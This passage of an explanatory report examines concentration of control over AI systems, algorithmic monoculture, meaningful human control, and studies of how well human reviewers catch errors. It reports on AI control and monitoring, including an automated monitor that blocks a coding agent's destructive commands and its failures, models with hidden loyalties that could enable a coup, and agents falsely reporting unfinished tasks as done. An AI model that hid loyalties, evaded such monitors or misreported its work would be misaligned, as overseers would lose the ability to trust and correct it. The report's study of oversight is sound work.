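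Control of an AI system also runs through chains of organizations and people, but most of it does not depend on owning shares. OpenAI's foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors regardless of how much of the company's stock it owns. The licensing agency's screener may depend on a contractor who writes its instructions, a cloud company that runs it and a developer that updates the underlying model. Any of these three might be able to change which applications the screener recommends.

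The most useful question the agency can take from this research is how small a group could dominate the system. It could ask how many people would have to cooperate to change the screener's criteria with nobody else able to stop them. If one person could do it alone, control is concentrated, even if the agency has ten suppliers and a board of fifteen.

### When three bodies follow one model

Suppose three oversight bodies have one vote each and need two votes to approve a deployment. Each has a third of the power on the normalised Banzhaf index. If two of them always follow the same AI model, the model's recommendation decides every case, and the third body has no power even though all three still have a vote.

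Researchers call the use of one algorithm across a whole field *algorithmic monoculture*. It can concentrate control without giving it to anyone in particular, since the model's developer may not know or care how the three bodies vote. This is still dangerous because one fault can decide every case, and anyone who becomes able to change the model gains control of the votes.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) argues that the chance of all the decision-makers failing together matters more than each one's error rate. How much it matters depends on the rule for combining their decisions. If a deployment needs approval from three bodies, and each wrongly approves 20% of dangerous systems, independent bodies would let through only 0.8% of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), while bodies that all follow one model would let through 20%.

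The result reverses if one approval is enough, because a company can then apply to each body in turn. Three independent bodies would let through 48.8% of dangerous systems (1 − 0.8³), while bodies that shared a model would still let through 20%. A shared model therefore weakens a system of vetoes but can protect against companies that shop around for a lenient regulator.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the danger of monoculture has been exaggerated. Critics fear that if all employers use one algorithm, the people it ranks low will never find work. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs stays the same. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one candidate goes without a job whether the firms share a ranking or use different ones. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one in three chance of being left out either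 way.

This reply does not apply well to oversight, because most licences are not scarce, and an agency can approve every application that meets its standard. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a person is more likely to succeed somewhere if the algorithms differ, when each decision-maker uses a fixed pass mark. They attribute this to there being more jobs in that scenario, which is odd for employment but normal for licences, loans and benefits.

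They take another objection more seriously, that one algorithm loses information that several different ones could contribute. A single system could combine several algorithms and perform at least as well, but they doubt this is practical. They also point out that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when it comes from one algorithm. For an oversight body, this means sharing a model can make a fault both more harmful and easier to trace.

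Buying models from different suppliers may not provide much independence. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

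Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. An agency that buys the two best models may therefore get two that fail on the same cases. The study tested models from 2025 and earlier, so the results may differ for current ones.

The comparison with random guessing probably makes the models look more dependent than they are, since some wrong answers are plausible enough to mislead people too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether models agree "too much" depends on how researchers assume independent models would behave. The measure also doesn't transfer directly to licensing, because two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong always give the same answer. An agency needs to know how often both models are wrong about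 the same application.

Kim and colleagues also found that when they used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked mistakes they shared with it as correct. An auditor that uses one AI model to check another would tend to miss shared mistakes in the same way.

### Who designs the agents

Counting models and suppliers does not show who decides what an AI system is for. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, August 2026) proposes that organisations measure the gap between their documented authority and the authority people exercise in practice. They would do this by comparing the official approver of past decisions with the person who actually made them, mapping who communicates with whom, and interviewing staff.

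Shariff argues that AI agents do not remove office politics but shift the advantage to whoever controls the agents' objectives and permissions. He would therefore audit three further things:

- who writes or approves an agent's objective
- who sets the limits on what it may do
- who controls the records it consults to find out whether it has permission to act

In the licensing agency, the audit might reveal that the commissioner officially sets policy while a contractor writes the screener's instructions and a database manager maintains the list of applications the screener may decide. One person doing all three jobs would be the most worrying case, because she could give the screener a new purpose, widen its limits and make the records show that it had permission.

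Under Shariff's proposed method, a result would count only after three people had confirmed it. Someone from the business side would check that the documented policy was current, an engineer that the evidence was complete, and someone from compliance or audit that the proposed use of the result was proportionate. If the same chief executive can dismiss all three, this is separation of duties rather than separation of powers. Shariff has not yet tested any part of the method. Mapping employees' communications would also raise serious privacy concerns.

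Researchers have also proposed an AI Power Disparity Index, which would compare the power of governments, technology companies, universities and civil society. For each relationship, it would describe one side's resources, how it can use them, which of the other side's actions it can affect and how strongly, and what the two sides would give up to apply or resist pressure. This would keep different kinds of power separate instead of combining them into one number. But the index is still a design, and groups as broad as "government" would not show whether one official controls a ministry's AI systems.

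### How merger control set its thresholds

A concentration threshold is a measured level of control above which a safeguard applies, such as disclosure or a second signature. Competition law has the longest experience with similar thresholds. In 1963 the US Supreme Court held that a bank merger giving one firm at least 30% of the Philadelphia market was presumptively unlawful. The judges found that 30% was clearly a dangerous share, but did not specify the smallest share that would be.

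In 1982 the Justice Department adopted the HHI for its merger guidelines and treated markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. (Competition authorities use percentages instead of fractions, so 0.18 becomes 1,800.) The government raised this threshold to 2,500, the HHI of a market with four equal firms, in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. It had acknowledged in the 1992 guidelines that such thresholds suggest more precision than economics can provide. Officials based the numbers partly on evidence, but they also had to judge how many harmful mergers they would tolerate to avoid blocking harmless ones.

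Merger thresholds are still useful because they rarely decide a case alone. Under the 2023 guidelines, regulators presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points, but the companies can rebut this with evidence. A separate law requires companies to notify the government of large deals and wait before completing them.

Companies must announce a merger, but control of an agency's decisions can shift gradually to an AI model as officials stop questioning its output. An oversight body would therefore need to choose which events trigger a measurement of concentration, such as buying a model, giving it a new task or adopting one that another overseer already uses.

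### What a threshold should trigger

The safeguard should become stronger as control becomes harder to reverse. Disclosure is the least burdensome safeguard and suits the early stages. If the licensing agency and its auditor use the same model, both should have to disclose this, so that courts and applicants know that two favourable opinions may not be independent. Disclosure alone does not stop a person who already has control.

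Requiring a second signature is more suitable when one person could change or redirect an important system. Under this two-person rule, neither person can act alone, so each has a veto. The US military applies such a rule to nuclear weapons, and two officers must act together to launch a land-based missile. But the rule binds the people who carry out a launch order, not the President, who can give the order alone. No other official has a formal right to veto it. Similarly, an AI company could require two engineers to approve every change to a model while its chief executive could still order changes alone.

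Under a two-person rule, the second person must be independent of the first. A second signature adds little if the second person's career depends on the first, or if both take advice from the same AI system. For the most serious decisions, the signatures should therefore come from separate institutions. Requiring any two of three named people to agree would let work continue when one of them is ill. Two-person rules are hard to evaluate because the abuses they deter leave no record.

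Forethought recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that governments buy military AI from several providers. The limit on one person's control is in effect a concentration threshold, though setting the number would be difficult. Forethought observes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so even a small fraction of an army's systems might be too much.

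Breaking up an organisation is the most drastic response and the hardest to undo. It makes most sense when one actor can decide vital outcomes and requiring a second signature would not be a real check because that actor chooses who signs. For AI, a breakup may also fail to create independence. If a court split an AI developer into two companies and each kept a copy of the same model, agencies could choose between two suppliers and still get the same mistakes.

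### Control that no index counts

Every index depends on a list of recognised shares, votes or permissions. These lists omit a party donor who can end a minister's career, an engineer who kept an old administrator password, and a model with a secret loyalty. Forethought recommends looking for secret loyalties in models, their training data and their training code, but expects them to be hard to detect. If an auditor relies on AI tools from the model's developer, those tools might share the loyalty.

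Thresholds also affect the people they measure. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that regulators who measure computing power draw attention to some risks and away from others, and that the few firms holding the relevant data gain influence over what counts as evidence. A threshold for control would have the same weakness. If it counted job titles or shareholdings, someone seeking control would have reason to acquire it through an adviser or a supplier.

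Exercises can reveal some of what is missing from the records. The licensing agency could announce a test in which the appeal tribunal orders it to suspend the screener, and see whether the screener stops and who has to agree. It could also ask an outside team to try to change the screener's criteria using only one employee's access. Neither exercise would expose a donor's private influence over a minister, which journalists, courts and people willing to talk are more likely to reveal.

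None of the main AI regimes in the EU and the United States has a concentration threshold in this sense. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and California's SB 53 applies its strictest duties to developers with large models and high revenue. Both thresholds are based on size, and neither covers whether one person can direct the model or whether several overseers depend on it.

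The nearest equivalents come from other fields. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", which it identifies mainly by their revenue or market value and their number of users. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance are closer to the problem of a shared model. Before signing certain technology contracts, banks must consider whether they are becoming too dependent on one provider. An AI oversight body could make the same assessment before buying a screener, and include the models that its court, auditor and fellow regulators already use.

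## What counts as meaningful human control

Dividing control among several officials helps only if each can affect what an AI system does. Meaningful human control is human involvement that can change the outcome and provides a basis for holding someone responsible for it. Campaigners coined the phrase when discussing autonomous weapons. Engineers, philosophers and legislators now apply it to cars, hospitals and welfare offices, but disagree about what it requires.

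### From weapons to general use

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate over autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, was responding to a contradiction in British policy. A defence minister had promised Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step" that could be entirely legal.

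Article 36 replied that a promise of human control means little by itself, since a human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission. It asked that the operator and the planners have information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects. It also asked that a human take a positive action to start the attack, and that the people who assess the information and carry out the attack be accountable for the result. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control had to be more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

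The demand was for meaningful human control over *individual attacks*. One attack could include several targets, but a weapon that went on to make further attacks, each needing fresh thought about the target and context, would no longer be under meaningful control. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that other people were dropping the words "individual attacks", which made it unclear whether humans were supposed to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. For example, a commander who decides when and where to launch a swarm of drones controls the weapon, but may not control any particular strike.

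*Meaningful human control* (2021) noted that the discussion was no longer exclusively military. For example, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) applies the idea to partially automated cars and compares how drivers behave with how much control they feel they have. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) report that people broadly accept the ideal but do not agree on a definition, and that the United States has criticised the phrase as subjective and ambiguous.

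### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed the definition that many later researchers use. They began with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces, for example, may see that a stranger in the street needs help but be unable to go out, because the phobia stops that reason from having any effect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an AI system as part of the process through which people act, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

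- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Tracking depends on what a system would do if the facts or reasons were different. In one case, a classifier learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies, and its answers were good. But it relied only on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A system can therefore give the right answers for a long time without tracking anything its users care about.

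Tracing fails if one person has the knowledge and another has the responsibility. Suppose programmers know that a weapon confuses farm tools with rifles, but assume that the army will allow for this. The commanders accept responsibility for using the weapon, but because they were poorly trained, they overestimate what it can do. No one meets both halves of the condition, even though everyone acts in good faith.

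Neither condition requires a human to be present when the system acts. The relevant reasons may be those of a designer or a legislator. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while other writers think following existing military targeting procedures is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can exercise control from a distance, but doubt that procedures will ensure control if commanders cannot realistically judge what the weapon will do.

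The conditions also don't guarantee good behaviour. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, and the weapon does what she wants, the attack is under meaningful human control, which makes her guilty of it.

### Three people who might be in control

Suppose the licensing agency gives a reviewer 20 seconds for each of the screener's 1,000 recommendations, or about five and a half hours a month. She will not reach page 40 of an application, even if it reveals that the company never tested its system on disabled people. She would approve the application with or without that page, so her approval does not depend on the reason for refusing. The screener may detect such gaps reliably, but then whoever designed it has the control. No fixed amount of time makes control meaningful, because simpler questions take less time to review. Twenty seconds would be plenty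 to check whether the application includes a signed certificate.

A designer who sets the screener's limits but never looks at a case has what Baum and Laux call anticipatory control, which can satisfy tracking better than this reviewer's approval does. If she makes the screener refuse every hiring system that lacks tests on older applicants, her reason determines the outcome of every such case. She also satisfies tracing if she understands the screener and accepts responsibility for its mistakes. However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a system's responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable, and she cannot verify it if she never reviews anything. Her control would weaken without her noticing if the supplier updated the model or companies learned which wording gets past it.

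An expert may have the time, knowledge and permission to overrule the screener, but her manager may mark her down whenever she does. Fischer and Ravizza say coercive threats can excuse people, because a threat can stop them from acting on reasons they recognise. A bad performance review is a much milder pressure, so its effect is a matter of degree. The expert might still overrule the screener to stop a dangerous medical device, but let a doubtful hiring tool pass. Her decisions would then track only the reasons strong enough to outweigh the penalty. A small burden can be reasonable, since having to write a two-sentence explanation would deter careless overrides more than justified ones.

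The penalty also gives control to the manager. The agency's decisions may closely track his reasons, including his wish to clear the queue. If he also understands the screener and accepts responsibility for it, the agency satisfies both conditions even though its expert cannot use her judgement. Anyone applying the test must therefore first decide whose reasons should count, because the theory does not specify this.

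### Five arguments for human control

The most common argument is that humans correct errors. It depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose a reviewer has a catch rate of 50%, meaning that she stops half of the screener's wrong recommendations, and that she also wrongly reverses 1% of the correct ones. If the screener gets 50 of 1,000 applications wrong, she corrects 25 and adds about 10 new mistakes, which leaves about 35. If a better screener gets only 10 wrong, she corrects 5 and again adds about 10, which leaves about 15. The same reviewer now does more harm than good. In general, she reduces the number of errors only if

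*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is her catch rate and *f* is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly reverses. With these figures, she stops being useful once the screener's error rate falls below about 2%. The formula counts all mistakes equally, though. A reviewer who causes ten short delays but stops one lethal approval may still be worth employing.

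The argument from responsibility holds even when errors are rare. A system that is wrong once in a million cases still harms someone, who can reasonably ask who will answer for it. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) distinguish answering for a harm from being to blame for it. They hold that a person who deploys a system owes an explanation to those it harms, within the scope of her role, even if she took every reasonable precaution. She may justify what happened by showing that it was not wrong, or admit that it was wrong but offer an excuse, such as that she could not reasonably have known about the danger.

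This kind of responsibility requires someone to have set the system up with care, but doesn't require anyone to approve each output. Compensation requires even less, since a law can make a company pay for all the harm its system does without proof that any individual was in control. The argument is strongest where compensation is not enough, as with war crimes, because a criminal conviction usually requires a person who knew what they were doing and could have acted otherwise.

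A third argument is based on dignity. The Holy See, among others, holds that it is wrong to let a machine decide whether a person lives or dies, however advanced the machine is. But a gunner who shells a town from miles away doesn't consider his victims as individuals any more than a machine does, and a civilian might reasonably prefer a machine that spares her to a soldier who kills her by mistake. These replies suggest that dignity should be weighed against lives saved. Dignity also matters more in decisions about killing or imprisonment than in decisions about parking permits.

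A related claim is that people have a right to be heard before someone decides their case. Hearings are useful partly because claimants know things that forms don't cover, and this benefit would shrink if machines made fewer mistakes. But being heard also matters to people apart from its effect on the outcome. In a 1990 experiment by the psychologists Lind, Kanfer and Earley, participants who could give their opinion only after the experimenter had set their work goals still rated the procedure as fairer than those with no say did. The result also points to a risk that an organisation could satisfy people with a hearing that has no power to change anything.

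The fourth argument is democratic legitimacy. Voters can remove a minister who makes a bad welfare rule, but not a model that does the same. Making the model more accurate doesn't answer this objection, because accuracy is measured against a standard, and the objection is about who may choose that standard. The argument supports human control over goals and rules much more strongly than it supports a human check on every case.

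Article 36 makes a similar point about the law of war. Commanders must judge whether the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and no formula sets the limit. People develop the law by arguing about such judgements, and give it force by choosing to obey it when they could break it. Article 36 therefore thinks that handing these judgements to machines would change the nature of the law, whatever the results of particular attacks. One could reply that people would still argue about the rules when programming the machines, though they would do so before knowing the circumstances.

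The fifth argument is that people must stay able to take over, and it becomes stronger as machines improve. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators to deal with its failures but takes away the practice they need to do so. If the licensing agency's supplier cut off the screener after five years, newer officials might never have judged an application without it, and signing its recommendations would not have taught them how. To keep them in practice, the agency could have its officials decide 50 applications a month unaided, which would take about eight hours at ten minutes each.

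If machines were more accurate, there would be much less reason to check their routine outputs, but people would still need to set the rules, answer for the results and be able to do the work when the machine fails.

### Blame without power

An organisation that accepts these arguments can still put the wrong person in charge. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may hold someone responsible for an accident even though that person had limited control over the automated system involved. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an association of ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

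One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude. They stalled the aircraft and did not recover. Many accounts blamed the pilots, who did make serious errors in the roughly four minutes they had control. But they had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions because the automation usually did the flying, and it returned control to them when the instruments were unreliable. The case is better evidence that blaming the pilots can leave out other causes than that the pilots had no power.

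*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* points out that people can also remain legally liable for an AI system they cannot steer. The tracing condition offers them limited protection. The reviewer with 20 seconds per case may understand the screener's faults and know that her managers will blame her for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the blame to be legitimate, so her managers should first ask whether she had the time, information and authority to prevent the mistake. If she did not, whoever gave her 20 seconds should answer for it. Elish's objection therefore applies to nominal control, and it gives organisations a reason to match each person's liability to their power.

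### Permission to use a bad system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that human oversight does not reliably prevent the harms that algorithms cause, but that requiring it makes officials and the public feel safe. Agencies can then adopt flawed algorithms that they might otherwise have had to reject, and avoid accountability for the results. Checking outputs one by one also cannot repair a system that should never have been making such decisions, such as one that measures the wrong thing.

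Green's argument depends on reviewers failing in practice, which they may do on some tasks and not others. It also assumes that agencies would be more cautious without the rule. Some would automate instead, as Australia's welfare department did with Robodebt. The averaging method was unlawful even when staff applied it, but the pace of their work had limited how many people it reached.

Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned human oversight. The public would then review the agency's case. This requirement would be sound even if Green is too pessimistic about human reviewers, because an agency whose reviewers work well could show that they do.

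### Setting limits in advance

Another objection is that approving each act gives people less control than setting limits beforehand. Baum and colleagues imagine a research leader whose AI agent handles her correspondence, with dozens of items an hour. If she approves every item, she has not really delegated the work. Over a week the agent declines many meetings, each for a good reason, such as a full diary. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals go to students she has a duty to supervise. She could have approved each refusal without noticing. Setting a minimum number of hours for students in advance would have prevented this pattern.

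Baum and colleagues propose that the person overseeing an AI agent write a "normative agenda" for it. The agenda would state the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should apply when no rule covers a case, and the events that should make it hand a matter back to the overseer. The overseer would then inspect what the agent had done and revise the agenda.

Baum and colleagues are right that advance limits control patterns better than individual approvals do. The limits work less well against surprises, since nobody can write a limit for a situation they have not imagined. They also need a mechanism that makes the agent follow them. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished, so the research leader would need to check what happened as well as the agent's account. They present advance limits as an addition to human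 intervention, not a replacement. They conclude that nobody should deploy an agent for high-risk work until an available technique can make it follow its agenda.

### How laws word the requirement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to listing what a human overseer needs. Companies must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, reverse it and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A separate article requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

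These provisions address the overseer's understanding more fully than their time or incentives. If an agency gave a trained official full authority and a stop button but only 20 seconds per case, a court would have to decide whether that was effective oversight. The Act also does not expressly forbid managers from giving poor performance ratings to staff who overrule the system, although a court might find that such a penalty deprived staff of real authority.

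The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The second check adds little unless each person judges the match without knowing the other's answer. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate, although a wrong match can do especially serious harm in those fields.

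Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. This amounts to a right to be heard, but people may find it harder to claim if a human spent 20 seconds approving the decision.

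European data protection authorities have tried to close that gap. Their guidelines don't count a token gesture as human involvement, and they require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The SCHUFA judgment closed another part of it. The court looked at what the outcome actually tracked, so a decisive score counts as an automated decision even when an employee signs the refusal.

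The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has wording close to the campaigners' phrase. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a signature alone is not enough. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision depended on profiling. But the Act also relaxed the underlying rule by allowing most significant automated decisions, as long as the organisation informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health records.

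The Act also lets a minister make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful involvement. This could clarify a vague phrase. But government departments also make automated decisions, so the executive would be proposing the standard for judging its own reviewers.

The US Department of Defense chose the word "judgment" instead of "control". Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment before launching a weapon, so the directive does not require a human to approve each target. Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks is much stricter. The directive does require senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it is internal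 policy, which the department can change without a vote in Congress.

### The weapons conference of November 2026

Governments had a chance to begin negotiating a common rule for autonomous weapons at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva in November 2026. They have discussed these weapons under the treaty for more than a decade. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability.

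According to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), governments agreed on Saturday 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing themselves to binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will develop the text and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference did not agree to "negotiate", a word to which some delegations had objected. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* adds that most countries supported a legally binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one.

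The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough, had supported a call for negotiations. States could negotiate a treaty through the Assembly, as they did for the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons. But every nuclear-armed state stayed out of that treaty, and the main developers of autonomous weapons might do the same.

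The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding agreement that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict all others. Nobody would need to define meaningful human control for the prohibited weapons, because no human role would make them lawful. Experts would still have to decide what people must know and be able to do when they use the restricted weapons.

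## How well human reviewers catch errors

Rules on human control usually assume that a competent person with authority over a system will stop some of its mistakes. Researchers can test this by measuring a reviewer's catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that she stops. As with the Durham police and their risk tool, researchers can learn little about the catch rate just from seeing that a reviewer often agrees with the system. They need to know which outputs were wrong, so the best evidence comes from experiments with planted errors and from real systems later found to have given bad advice.

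### One planted command

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve commands and file changes. In its "auto mode", a separate AI model checks the agent's actions instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. Anthropic made this mode the default for Pro, Max and Team subscribers in August 2026. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study that compared the automated check with human approval.

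A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

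The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89.0%). The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had blocked.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both a tester and the automated check, the two would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. Adding a human to the automated check would therefore have raised the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points. If the testers' misses had been independent of the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check let through (13.6% of 116). They caught 6, so the commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people too. The combined figure assumes that testers would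 behave the same way if they knew about the check, but they might well be less careful.

Testers appeared to scrutinize commands less as they received more requests, a decline called approval fatigue. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in the session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not report whether the command's timing was random. If it wasn't, the testers who got past 50 prompts may simply have been those who clicked through fastest.

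Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits if customers let agents run longer without interruption. The testers had no project of their own to protect and little background for judging a command. However, knowing that someone was watching may have made them more careful than usual. The study therefore measures casual approval better than it measures expert review. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

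The check does not catch 89% of harmful actions in every setting either. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that it missed 17% of 52 harmful actions that its agents had actually attempted, usually because it wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" some code has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An outside benchmark, *Shall We Approve?* (2026), found that the check let through many harmful commands whose effects are not apparent from their text. The check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. The gap between 89% and 13.6% is so wide that these limitations are unlikely to reverse it for people who approve commands as these testers did.

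### What users approve and reject

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A user can compare a plan with what she wanted, while a command may be a single line of code whose effects she cannot see. Some of the difference also arises because users may reject a safe plan when they prefer another design. For that reason, the rejection rate is good evidence that people read plans but weaker evidence that they would notice a dangerous one.

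Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that allowed this use of their data. An AI model graded each session on how harmful the action was, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for it. A score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

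This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each action by hand. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm overall. A model assigned the grades, which may be wrong about what the user wanted. The result is consistent with the experiment, but it could not support the case for auto mode on its own.

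### Hotline staff who overrode bad scores

Staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did considerably better in the 2010s with much simpler software. They decided which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would have to leave home, it labelled the investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

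A technical fault then fed wrong values, often zeros, into the tool, so some families received scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions up to December 2017.

Staff investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled by mistake, so they overrode false labels modestly more often than labels overall. They were better at noticing when the tool underestimated a risk. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. The investigations supported their judgement, because social workers accepted for services more than half of the families in this group whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families they visited.

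The staff had heard the call, had access to the family's records and time to read them, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, but their retrospective study cannot separate the causes. They also point out that newer staff, who have never worked without the score, might not do as well. Most of the scoring errors were small, and the "correct" score was only a prediction, so the study doesn't give a catch rate for serious mistakes.

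A randomised trial gives stronger evidence that child-protection workers can use an algorithm well. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave some workers live access to a risk algorithm for allocating investigations. In a sample of 4,681, access reduced children's hospital admissions for injury by 21%. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk without mechanically following the predictions, and notes of their discussions suggest that the algorithm let them concentrate on information it lacked. Grimon and Mills calculate that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone, but this comparison comes from a simulation.

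How often people override an automated system doesn't show how well they catch its errors, since a judge who rejected 30% of recommendations at random would have the same override rate as one who rejected the right 30%. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, judges in one trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and several other studies also found frequent overrides. Yet one of the studies it covers found that only a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm.

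### Doctors given wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first 10 correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
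|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group of radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment was artificial, and a hospital would probably soon stop using a product that was wrong in 30% of cases. But such frequent mistakes should have made the radiologists suspicious, and many still followed the suggestions.

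Wrong advice can also be worse than no advice. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, reported in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, participants made less accurate diagnoses with incorrect AI recommendations than they did unaided. Explanations did not reliably prevent this. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy even when the system displayed a visual explanation.

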